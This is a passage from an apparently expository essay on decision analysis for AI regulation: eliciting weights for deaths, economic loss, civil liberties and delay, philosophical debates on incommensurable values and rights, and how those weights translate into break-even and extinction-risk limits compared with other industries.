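Asking the questions in both directions also helps. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to trade off the rent of a flat, the distance to work and the distance to the shops. The middle attribute got an average weight of 27% when participants adjusted the level of their most important attribute, and 33% when they made tradeoffs against their least important attribute. Combining the two sets of answers gave 30%. For one participant, the two directions differed by 66 percentage points.

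Sun and colleagues conclude that combining the answers reduces anchoring. Combining them does make the result depend less on which question comes first, but a compromise between two biased answers may still be wrong. The questions were also hard. The researchers excluded 68 people who gave answers outside the allowed range or the same answer to every midvalue question, and another 36 did not finish.

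Starting points also affect the shape of a value function. In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) found that the first number the analyst mentioned shifted people's midvalues. Offering an opposite starting point, or none, reduced the effect. An analyst looking for the midvalue of a 24-month delay should therefore not start by suggesting 12 months.

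Training may also help. Pöyhönen reports that people who had learned how the method works showed less bias, but the groups were small and the results preliminary. There is even less evidence from real decisions. In *There is hope in attribute weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised that recent reports on real applications didn't discuss these biases. According to Pöyhönen's thesis, one simple reason is that analysts don't check for them.

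Repeated questions can expose mistakes, but consistent answers aren't always good. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's tradeoff task, inconsistency roughly doubled as the number of attributes rose from three to five. Only 36 of the 373 participants were perfectly consistent, and all of them had weighted every attribute equally. Another 35 gave an answer that implied one of their chosen attributes had no value. An analyst who used only a consistency score would have rated the 36 most highly, though some of them may have been avoiding the work.

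Replacing single weights with ranges can show whether a bias could change the choice, though it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the panel allows ten points either way on its scores for delay, economic loss and liberties. Deaths and economic loss together then have between 54% and 67% of the weight. The strict limit comes out ahead only if they have at least about 56%, so the panel's weights don't determine which limit to choose. In the crayfish study, by contrast, wide ranges still ruled out three of the six options. Pöyhönen reports that ranges also helped groups structure their discussion of traffic plans, though this doesn't show that their weights were more accurate.

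The analyst should elicit the weights in several ways and make the ranges at least wide enough to include all the results, because a panel can be confident in its scores without knowing how much they depend on the method. Varying the points for economic loss by ten either way puts the value per death between $83 million and $125 million, but the SMART and swing patterns in the table give $175 million and $62.5 million, both outside that range.

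## Whether some harms should not be traded at all

Better questions can make a panel's exchange rates between harms more reliable, but only if reasonable rates exist, and some philosophers doubt that they do.

Critics dispute two assumptions of the additive value model. The first is completeness, which means that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The model assumes this because it scores every policy with a single number, V. The second is compensation, which means that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another, however different they are. With the panel's weights, five years of general monitoring of private AI use is as bad as 4,000 deaths. Getting new models 16 months earlier, or avoiding $400 billion in losses, would also make up for that monitoring. Someone might accept the monitoring to prevent 4,000 deaths but find the other two exchanges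 outrageous.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells his example of someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concluded that neither career is better and that they are not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

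A panel can run the same test on the strict and loose limits. Suppose it has no preference between them, and the analyst then lowers the forecast for the strict limit from 2,000 deaths to 1,900. If the panel still has no preference, it can't have thought the two limits equally good. No single score could represent its view, because if V were equal for the original pair, the panel would have to prefer the improved strict limit. Wang (2025) argues similarly in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI systems that choose by maximising a weighted score cannot identify two options as incommensurable.

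Some philosophers reject the argument because they think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, think the explanation is that "better" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and there may likewise be borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better than another.

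Ruth Chang thinks that the options are comparable, but that they can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but their work was too different for them to be equally creative. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A tiny difference in talent shouldn't make two artists incomparable, so he must also be comparable with the next one up, and so on back to Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument is flawed, since similar small steps could seem to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald.

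A regulator can use several sets of weights instead of one without settling whether the panel's difficulty comes from ignorance, vagueness or parity. Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory of value suggests how to interpret these sets. In his theory, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If each reasonable set of weights represents a permissible preference, the strict limit is better than the loose one only if it ranks higher under every set.

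Suppose the panel again allows ten points either way on its scores for delay, economic loss and liberties, and the loose limit still leads to 4,000 deaths. The strict limit is then better under every set of weights if it leads to fewer than 1,800 deaths, and worse under every set if it leads to more than 3,200. Between those figures, neither limit is better. Lowering the strict limit's forecast from 2,000 deaths to 1,900 doesn't settle the choice, just as making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice in Raz's example, but lowering it to 1,700 does. The small-improvement argument is therefore compatible with using a range of weights, though not with using a single set.

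### Goods that people value in different ways

Elizabeth Anderson objects to common scales because she thinks comparing the overall value of two goods makes sense only if it serves a practical purpose. Ranking every work of art, for example, would be pointless. She also thinks that some goods play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them directly is incoherent. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what they owe to each person, and doesn't need to work out which relationship is worth more.

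Chang replied that people sometimes do have to make the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. An AI regulator has to make them because any limit it chooses affects both safety and privacy. Anderson's point about obligations is harder to answer. A regulator that asked what it owed the people it monitored might conclude that it owed them a court hearing or an explanation, neither of which is an amount of monitoring. An analyst can write some of these duties into the attribute, as the running example does by requiring a court order at level 2, but only after someone has worked out what the duties are.

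The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* that people value things in different ways, which can't be reduced to a single metric. In one of his examples, someone who cancels lunch with a friend feels bad, but couldn't properly offer the friend $20 as compensation. The Yavapai people of Arizona took a similar view of their land when they refused money for it during the dispute over the proposed Orme Dam.

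Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz took this to show that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He didn't think it showed that companionship is worth more than money, since someone who chooses the money isn't being irrational. Chang objected that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

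A panel might accept more monitoring to prevent deaths, and trade deaths against money, but refuse to trade people's privacy for money. An additive model can't represent that refusal, because the first two exchange rates together set a price for privacy. The panel would have to either accept that price or stop using one score for all four attributes.

### Rights as limits

Robert Nozick held that rights are constraints on what people may do to each other, rather than goods for a government to maximize. Suppose a government could monitor everyone's AI use to prevent an even greater amount of spying by criminals. If only the total amount of spying mattered, the government should do it. On Nozick's view, the monitoring would still violate rights, and a government may not violate some people's rights even to prevent more violations by others.

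Treating privacy as a constraint differs from giving it an enormous weight. James Griffin uses "trumping" for cases in which any amount of one good, however small, is more valuable than any amount of another. A regulator that thought privacy trumped everything else would try to reduce monitoring whatever the effect on anything else. One that treated privacy as a constraint would only have to avoid certain kinds of monitoring, and could then weigh deaths, money and delay in the usual way. The rights objection therefore rules out a score that covers every possible policy, but allows one for choosing among policies that respect people's rights.

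Rights are harder to apply to risks of death. If everyone had an absolute right not to have others put their life at any risk, nobody could drive a car or release a frontier model. A right against risk has to allow some probability of harm, such as the 1 in 10,000 a year that the British nuclear limit allows for members of the public. Someone has to choose that number, and a theory of rights doesn't supply it.

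Many philosophers who believe in constraints also think those constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. A government might be forbidden to monitor everyone to save 4,000 people, but allowed to do so to save 4 million. Such a threshold implies a trade-off between monitoring and lives saved, but only at that point. It doesn't follow that saving 2 million people would justify half as much monitoring.

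A regulator could also adopt a fixed limit without believing that rights are fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a form of consequentialism that judges rules by their results and acts by whether they follow the rules. Officials often overestimate emergencies and find other uses for surveillance, so a rule against general monitoring might do more good than letting them decide case by case.

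### Whether policies trade these things anyway

Defenders of weighting reply that governments can't avoid these tradeoffs. Any limit on frontier AI will allow some risk of death and cause some losses, whether or not the regulator says how it compared them. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, observe that nobody can spend all their resources on protecting the environment, human life or any other single thing. A regulator that refuses to state the weights it gives these harms may be hiding them, perhaps without realizing it.

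But choosing between two goods doesn't show that they share a scale. Someone can give up a musical career to become a lawyer without deciding that law is worth more. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is no worse than any other. The second kind of choice is possible even when some options are incommensurable. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) also argues that people can be justified in choosing between incomparable options. Mather concludes in *Law-making and Incommensurability* that legislators facing incommensurable options can still make many choices but should avoid dogmatism.

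The rejoinder is right about a single choice, since governments do trade off lives against liberties, giving up some of one to get more of the other. But choosing the strict limit shows only that the regulator was willing to make that particular exchange, not that it must use the same rate next time.

Without a rate, though, a series of defensible choices can end badly. Suppose a regulator considers the loose limit incommensurable with two versions of the strict limit, one leading to 2,000 deaths and the other to 2,100. It could defend switching from the first strict version to the loose limit, and later from the loose limit to the second strict version, but 100 more people would die than if it had kept the first.

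Broome thinks someone can reasonably change course like this only if they repudiate their earlier choice. Chang thinks people can give themselves a new reason to stick with an option by committing to it. A regulator could do something similar by publishing its reasons, treating each decision as a precedent, and announcing when it changes its mind.

If several limits are rationally permissible, the decision also becomes partly a question of who has the authority to make it. Experts can estimate how many people each limit would save, but their expertise gives them no special claim to choose between two limits when neither is better. They need a mandate from someone else to make that choice.

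### Protected values and taboo tradeoffs

Many people say some of their values are absolute. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially economic ones. They proposed that these protected values come from rules about how to act, so people care about taking part in a wrong as well as its results. For example, Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them would make no difference. People with this protected value also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

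A panel member who believed privacy should never be traded against other goods might refuse to score the five levels of monitoring. If the analyst recorded the refusal as an infinite weight, it would outweigh everyone else's answers, and a second member who placed an absolute value on human life could make any decision impossible.

People also get angry at others for making such tradeoffs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked student political activists about buying and selling various things. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 2.7 for ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and 4.5 for "taboo" ones, such as votes or human organs. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo purchases, so what people consider taboo depends partly on ideology.

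In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Outrage averaged 1.5 when the director quickly chose to save the boy, 3.4 when he saved the boy after long thought, and 5.7 when he thought for a long time and kept the money for other needs. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, people were less outraged if he took his time.

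Swing weighting requires a panel to think long and carefully about how large an economic loss is as bad as a death. The public might condemn the panel for deliberating about this, even if it ended up giving lives a very high weight. Such anger could cause trouble, but it wouldn't show that the panel was wrong.

How a tradeoff is described also affects how people react to it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. An AI company could exploit this by describing a delay in its sales as a delay in curing cancer. That description would be fair if the delay caused deaths, so the regulator should ask for evidence of how many.

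Baron and Leshner tested whether people who say they would never accept an action, whatever its benefits, still say so after reflection. They first interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. The students rejected an action "no matter how great the benefits" 57% of the time. When the interviewer asked for benefits that might justify these actions, the students could think of some in about half the cases, but they changed only 10% of their absolute answers.

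In another experiment, some of the 63 participants looked for exceptions to half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the rest (from 46% to 47%). Across the whole experiment, people reconsidered 51 absolute answers and gave up 17 of them. Most of the exceptions they found involved more of the same good, such as sacrificing one species to save several, and only nine involved a different good.

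Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results support this only in part, because two-thirds of the absolute answers in that experiment did not change. Asking for exceptions may also have led participants to think they ought to find some, and most of the participants were students. Participants who found exceptions would not necessarily accept money. Someone might allow surveillance to prevent a massacre but refuse it for economic growth.

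Probability made a bigger difference. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefits were certain. The right-hand column covers cases in which they had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even if it did none.

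| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Some people who call a harm unacceptable will still accept a small enough chance of it. This is encouraging for risk thresholds, because people may be able to agree on a maximum probability without agreeing on how to weigh the harm against other losses and benefits.

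But small risks add up. Baron and Leshner point out that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. If each of 500 independent releases has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 39%. A limit should therefore cover the total risk over a period as well as the risk from each model.

### Fixed limits before any weighting

The simplest way to respect a right is to rule out policies that violate it and weigh only the rest. Suppose someone proposes a third policy to the regulator in the running example, under which models would come out immediately and the government would monitor all private use.

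| | Strict limit | Loose limit | General monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Economic loss | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Civil liberties | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Delay | 6 months | None | None |
| V | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

General monitoring has the best weighted score. But if the legislature has forbidden any monitoring above level 2, the highest level that still requires a court order, the regulator must reject general monitoring, and the strict limit ranks first instead. That restriction leads to 1,500 more deaths and a six-month delay. Legislators should know this when they set the monitoring limit, even if they think it is worth it.

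The panel couldn't get the same result just by giving liberties a very high weight. For level 4 to always score below level 2, the difference between them would have to be worth more than the other three swings combined, which total 210 points. On a linear scale, the full liberties swing would then need a score above 420, and each level would count for more than 105 points. Preventing 10,000 deaths scores only 100, so checking the identity of people who want advanced help with virology, which is level 1, would count as worse than 10,000 deaths. A fixed limit can rule out general monitoring entirely without exaggerating the harm of an identity check.

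The fixed limit halves the range for liberties, so the analyst should halve the score for liberties to keep the same exchange rates.

EU law has a similar two-stage structure. Under Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction on a right must respect the "essence" of that right and be proportionate. In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. General monitoring of what people write to an AI system looks very similar to such access.

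Fixed limits can conflict. If the legislature also ruled out any policy that would lead to more than 1,000 deaths, none of the three policies would be allowed. The legislature would then have to decide which limit takes priority, or allow an exception. For example, it might let a court permit more monitoring for 90 days if the court found that an attack was likely to kill more than 100,000 people. Such a narrow exception would also reflect the view that rights give way in extreme cases.

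This procedure sorts policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can serve directly as an AI risk limit. It works best for a government's own actions. Officials can be sure of staying below level 3, but they can't be sure that a model will never kill anyone, so a fixed limit on deaths has to be a limit on the probability of deaths. Someone also has to choose where to put the limit, and a policy that falls just short fails however much good it would do.

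### Outranking methods

Outranking methods compare options in pairs without adding up their scores. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in France in the 1960s. In a simple version, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on attributes that together carry enough of the weight, but being much worse on any single attribute acts as a veto.

Suppose the regulator requires an option to have 55% of the weight to pass the first test. The strict limit passes because it is better than the loose one on deaths and economic loss, which together have 60%. But if the regulator also vetoes any option with more than five months' extra delay, the strict limit fails the second test. The loose limit fails the first test because it has only 40% of the weight, so neither outranks the other. The method can therefore leave two options unranked, which a single score can't do.

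The weights in outranking work like votes rather than exchange rates, so the regulator would need to ask the panel a different question. In the simplest version, an option gets the same credit for one fewer death as for 2,000 fewer, although later versions let analysts account for the size of the difference. Outranking can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a problem familiar from voting theory.

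An outranking method could still provide a usable limit. A later version, ELECTRE TRI, sorts options into categories by comparing each with a reference case. The regulator might describe a policy it considers barely acceptable, with 3,000 deaths, a $150 billion loss, level 2 monitoring and a six-month delay, and approve only policies that outrank it. The strict limit would pass, because it is at least as good on every attribute, and the loose limit would fail. General monitoring would pass, because it is at least as good on attributes carrying 84% of the weight, unless the regulator vetoed anything two levels worse on liberties. Companies could predict the result, but the regulator would have to defend its choice of reference case.

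### Sets of weights

A regulator can also keep the additive model and use many sets of weights. This produces a partial ranking, in which one policy ranks above another only if it scores higher with every set. To set a limit, the regulator could choose a baseline, such as not releasing a model. It would then reject a release that scored worse than the baseline with every set of weights, approve one that scored better with every set, and refer the rest to officials who answer to the public. The British nuclear scheme has a similar middle range.

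The set has to exclude some weights. Otherwise, an analyst can rule out only policies that another policy matches or beats on every attribute, and all three policies in the running example would remain. Wang describes how researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States, eliminated the ones that failed this test, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Wang also notes that the test is too weak to rule out having a piece of cake when the alternative is preventing the Holocaust, because having the cake is better on one attribute.

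Risk raises a further problem, which Caspar Hare illustrated with a puzzle. Suppose outcomes A and B are on a par, and would remain so if either were slightly improved. One action leads to an improved A if a coin lands heads and an improved B if it lands tails. The other leads to B on heads and A on tails, without the improvements. The first action seems better, since it offers the same chances of A and B plus a guaranteed improvement. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the two actions' outcomes are on a par.

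Hare would choose the first action. A regulator who compares expected scores under different sets of weights would too, because each improvement raises the score under every set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus among philosophers on whether this choice is right, so a regulator who uses this approach takes a side in an open dispute.

### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a researcher at the University of Sussex, developed multicriteria mapping to show how people disagree about a technology. He and Sue Mayer used it in the late 1990s to study genetically modified crops in Britain. In separate interviews, participants choose their own criteria, give every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each, and then weight the criteria. They can also reject an option on principle without scoring it, so someone with a protected value doesn't have to say how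 much of it they would trade away.

The output is a chart for each person showing how well and how badly each option might do. For AI, the charts might show that security officials and privacy campaigners agree about how many attacks level 3 monitoring would prevent but disagree about whether the government should ever impose it. More research wouldn't settle that disagreement, though it might help if they disagreed about the number of attacks.

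Before drafting a risk limit, a regulator could use a set of charts to find out which policies almost everyone rejects. The charts could also reveal options the regulator had left out, since participants can add their own. They can't serve as the limit itself, because they don't determine which policies are acceptable when people disagree.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, including Robert Lempert, developed robust decision making for choices in which nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails to meet its goals. They then revise the policy to handle those conditions and simulate it again.

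The analysis might show that, under the strict limit, deaths stay below 3,000 in most futures, but not if thieves steal a model within its first six months and hospitals also take more than a year to prepare for an epidemic. The regulator could then require better security before release, or plan to tighten the limit if a theft occurred. Analysts can report deaths, losses, monitoring and delay separately, without having to combine them.

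The output is a list of each policy's weaknesses, often with warning signs that should trigger a change. Those triggers could form part of an AI risk limit, especially since there are many kinds of AI disaster whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. But the simulations can't determine which outcomes should count as failures. The regulator has to decide that 3,000 deaths would be too many before the analysts can search for futures in which that many people die.

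## Turning the weights into a limit on risk

The panel's weights can rank policies whose results are certain, but a risk limit has to state how likely a disaster may be. Suppose a company wants to release a model now, and the regulator could make it wait six months. Releasing now gains some value, G, because people get the benefits sooner. It also brings a probability, p, of a harmful event that waiting would have prevented and that would cost some value, L. On average, releasing now changes the overall score V by G − pL. The change is positive as long as p is below the break-even probability:

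p* = G / L

Under the panel's weights, a 24-month delay has a harm score of 0.24, so a six-month delay scores 0.06. An event that kills 10,000 people and causes $500 billion in losses scores 0.40 + 0.20, or 0.60. The break-even probability is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 10%. The panel can check this by converting the harms to deaths. A 10% chance of the event amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and $50 billion in expected losses. At the panel's rates, the $50 billion is equivalent to another 500 deaths, and the total of 1,500 is the number of deaths the panel would accept to avoid a six-month delay.

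The same formula gives the least that a precaution must achieve. One extra level of monitoring costs 0.04, so it must cut the probability of the event by at least 0.04 ÷ 0.60, or 6.7 percentage points. If the chance of the event is only 5%, the extra monitoring isn't worth it even if it eliminates the risk. (Where a legislature has fixed a limit on monitoring, this calculation applies only below that limit.)

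The panel's scoring habits affect the 10% break-even probability less than they affected the value of a life. The SMART and swing patterns of scores from the earlier experiment would make it 11% and 12.5%, respectively. Replacing the panel's $100 million per death with the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million has a larger effect, lowering the break-even probability to 3.3% if the panel keeps its comparison of delay with deaths and raising it to 23% if the panel keeps its comparison of delay with money.

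In the formula, p is only the part of the risk that waiting removes. If the chance of the event is 15% now and would still be 9% in six months, waiting removes six percentage points, which is too little to justify the delay. A longer wait might be worthwhile if it removed more. Gan (2026) makes a similar point about proposals to slow AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Extra time is valuable only if safety research produces protection in that time, and nobody has measured how quickly it does so.

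### Comparison with limits in other industries

Regulators in other industries set far lower limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others, in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million a year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion a year, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The panel's 10% is 100,000 to 10 billion times as high, for an event that kills ten times as many people.

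A like-for-like comparison gives an even worse result. An event with 1,000 deaths and no economic loss counts as a loss of 0.04, so the formula gives 150%. This means the panel would accept 1,000 certain deaths to get AI six months earlier.

The panel may have overvalued early access, but errors in the weights could hardly explain the whole gap. The break-even probability for the panel's event would be one in a million only if a six-month delay were about as bad as 0.015 deaths. Anyone who expects AI to help doctors at all would consider the delay much worse than that.

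The limits also differ in scope. A country has many tunnels and chemical plants, and each of their limits covers only one site. Closing one tunnel does society much less harm than delaying a technology that billions of people use, so a smaller risk is enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping it open. The break-even probability is the most risk worth accepting when the only alternative is to wait, so a regulator may set a far lower limit if the risk is easy to reduce. If a week of extra testing would cut the risk of releasing a model from 9% to 1%, the regulator should require it, even though 9% is below the break-even probability.

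Finally, the regulators may be wrong. Most seem to have copied their limits from one another, and the limits in the survey vary by a factor of 100,000, so the panel had no single standard to match. Still, a panel that learned of the gap should reconsider its answers, especially whether it would really accept 1,000 certain deaths for six months' earlier access.

### Yearly limits and limits on one decision

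The British and Swiss limits apply to every year of operation, while the panel's 10% applies to one release and covers five years. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year, which narrows the gap only slightly. The number of releases matters more, because their risks add up. To keep the total at 2.1% a year with 20 releases a year, the regulator would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.1%.

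The formula can handle repeated releases if G includes only what each model adds beyond the models already available. If a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, people gain little from getting it early, and that gain justifies little risk.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Gan shows how such a risk accumulates. Twelve months at 1% give a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^–0.12, or about 11%. If five companies each used their full allowance, the chance would be 45%. A monthly cap on each company could therefore allow a very high total risk, even if it sounds strict.

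Koessler and colleagues note that counting only the harm that occurs within 12 months of a release would fit the business year, but would leave out harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

### Attitude to risk

Multiplying V by a probability assumes that the panel is neutral about risk, but the panel only compared improvements that were certain to happen. To test the assumption, an analyst can ask the panel to choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads means 10,000 deaths and tails means a $500 billion loss. In the second, heads means both disasters and tails means neither. The additive model gives the gambles the same score, since each disaster has a 50% chance in both. Someone who prefers the first gamble wants to avoid both disasters happening together, and an additive model can't represent that preference.

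Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form of multi-attribute utility can. For four attributes it is:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)(1 + kk₃u₃)(1 + kk₄u₄)

Each u is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects the panel's attitude to gambles on one attribute, and U is the overall utility. The formula requires that this attitude doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes.

To find k₁, the analyst asks the panel to choose between a certain outcome, with no deaths but every other attribute at its worst, and a gamble that puts every attribute at either its best or its worst. If the panel is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, k₁ is 0.60. The analyst then sets the constant k so that U equals 1 when every attribute is at its best. If the panel's four answers, one for each attribute, add up to 1, k is 0 and the model is additive. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative,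 and the loss from several disasters together is greater than the sum of the losses from each alone.

Suppose the panel's answers are 0.60 for deaths, 0.36 for delay, 0.30 for economic loss and 0.24 for liberties. These are in the same proportions as the original weights but add up to 1.5, which makes k about –0.74. The overall harm is now 0.032 for six months' delay and 0.46 for the event, so the break-even probability falls from 10% to about 7%. This is a modest change for a method that requires asking the panel much harder questions, and the panel's attitude to the size of a single disaster can matter far more.

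### Catastrophe aversion

Catastrophe aversion means treating one event with many deaths as worse than the same number of separate deaths. If the panel counts each death in the 10,000-death event ten times, the loss from deaths rises from 0.40 to 4.0. The total loss from the event is then 4.2, and the break-even probability falls to about 1.4%.

Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear regulator builds this attitude into a formula. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, the limit on the yearly probability is one in 100,000 divided by N squared, so the limit falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold.

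| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10 million |

If all deaths counted equally, the last column would be constant. Instead, each death in an accident that kills 10,000 counts 1,000 times as much as one in an accident that kills ten. With that multiplier, the panel's break-even probability would be about 0.015%. That is still far above the Dutch limit, so catastrophe aversion explains only part of the gap between the panel and the regulators.

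There are reasons to think death tolls understate the harm of large disasters. An epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, and a big enough one can bring down a government. But if the economic loss attribute already counts some of this damage, multiplying the deaths counts it twice. The multiplier can also lead to more deaths overall. A regulator that counted each death in a catastrophe ten times would let almost 100,000 people die in separate accidents to prevent one event that killed 10,000. It should be able to explain to the families of those 100,000 why it gave their deaths less weight.

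Uncertainty about how many people an event would kill can also lead a regulator to a stricter limit, even without any aversion to catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. Suppose the event has a 99% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 10 million. The average is then about 110,000 deaths, and the break-even probability falls to 1.3%. An analyst who used the most likely death toll of 10,000 would set the limit almost eight times too high.

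### Extinction

To cover human extinction, the analyst would have to widen the range for deaths from 10,000 to about 8 billion. On a linear scale, this makes the swing on deaths 800,000 times as large. The combined weight of the other three attributes falls from 60% to about two millionths of the total. Six months' delay is still equivalent to 1,500 deaths, so avoiding it justifies an extinction risk of 1,500 in 8 billion, or about one in 5 million.

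A panel that kept its old scores after the range widened would still arrive at 10%, more than 500,000 times as high. This is another reason to ask about smaller numbers of deaths and multiply.

The answer also depends on what AI would do in those six months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, avoiding a six-month delay would justify accepting a 0.4% risk of extinction, about 20,000 times the panel's figure. Agreeing on the weights wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI could do for medicine.

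Bostrom also compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

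It doesn't follow that a 97% risk is acceptable. At that level, almost certainly everyone dies, and a tiny chance of enormously long lives keeps the average lifespan up. Few people would take such a gamble for themselves. With constant death rates, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lowers the break-even probability from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also examines delays that make AI safer, and often finds a short one worthwhile. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

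A limit on extinction risk may also leave out outcomes that are nearly as bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of people's power to shape their future. Such a loss would score zero on a count of deaths if everyone survived it.

### Economic models of tolerable extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10% but might kill everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The break-even risk is therefore 0.10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year, so if the actual risk is 2%, it is best never to use the AI.

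If the extinction risk from using AI is 1% a year, people should use it for a while and then stop, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%.

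Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
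| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, utility can never exceed a maximum, so even infinite consumption adds little. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, an average American's life today scores 6, and a life of unlimited wealth scores 7. Someone who expected no growth without AI would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to go from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

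Longer lives raise the limit so much because this maximum doesn't apply to them. Someone who has everything money can buy may still want another hundred years of life. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, and an AI regulator should ask for evidence about medicine in particular.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about wealth with a model in which extinction risk rises with consumption. They find that society should accept very little extinction risk when their equivalent of γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, and much more when it is 1 or below. Jones finds the results at or below 1 unappealing because they imply that even the smallest chance of survival justifies a gamble on infinite consumption. That is a good reason to prefer values above 1, but it means choosing γ by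 judging whether its results are acceptable.

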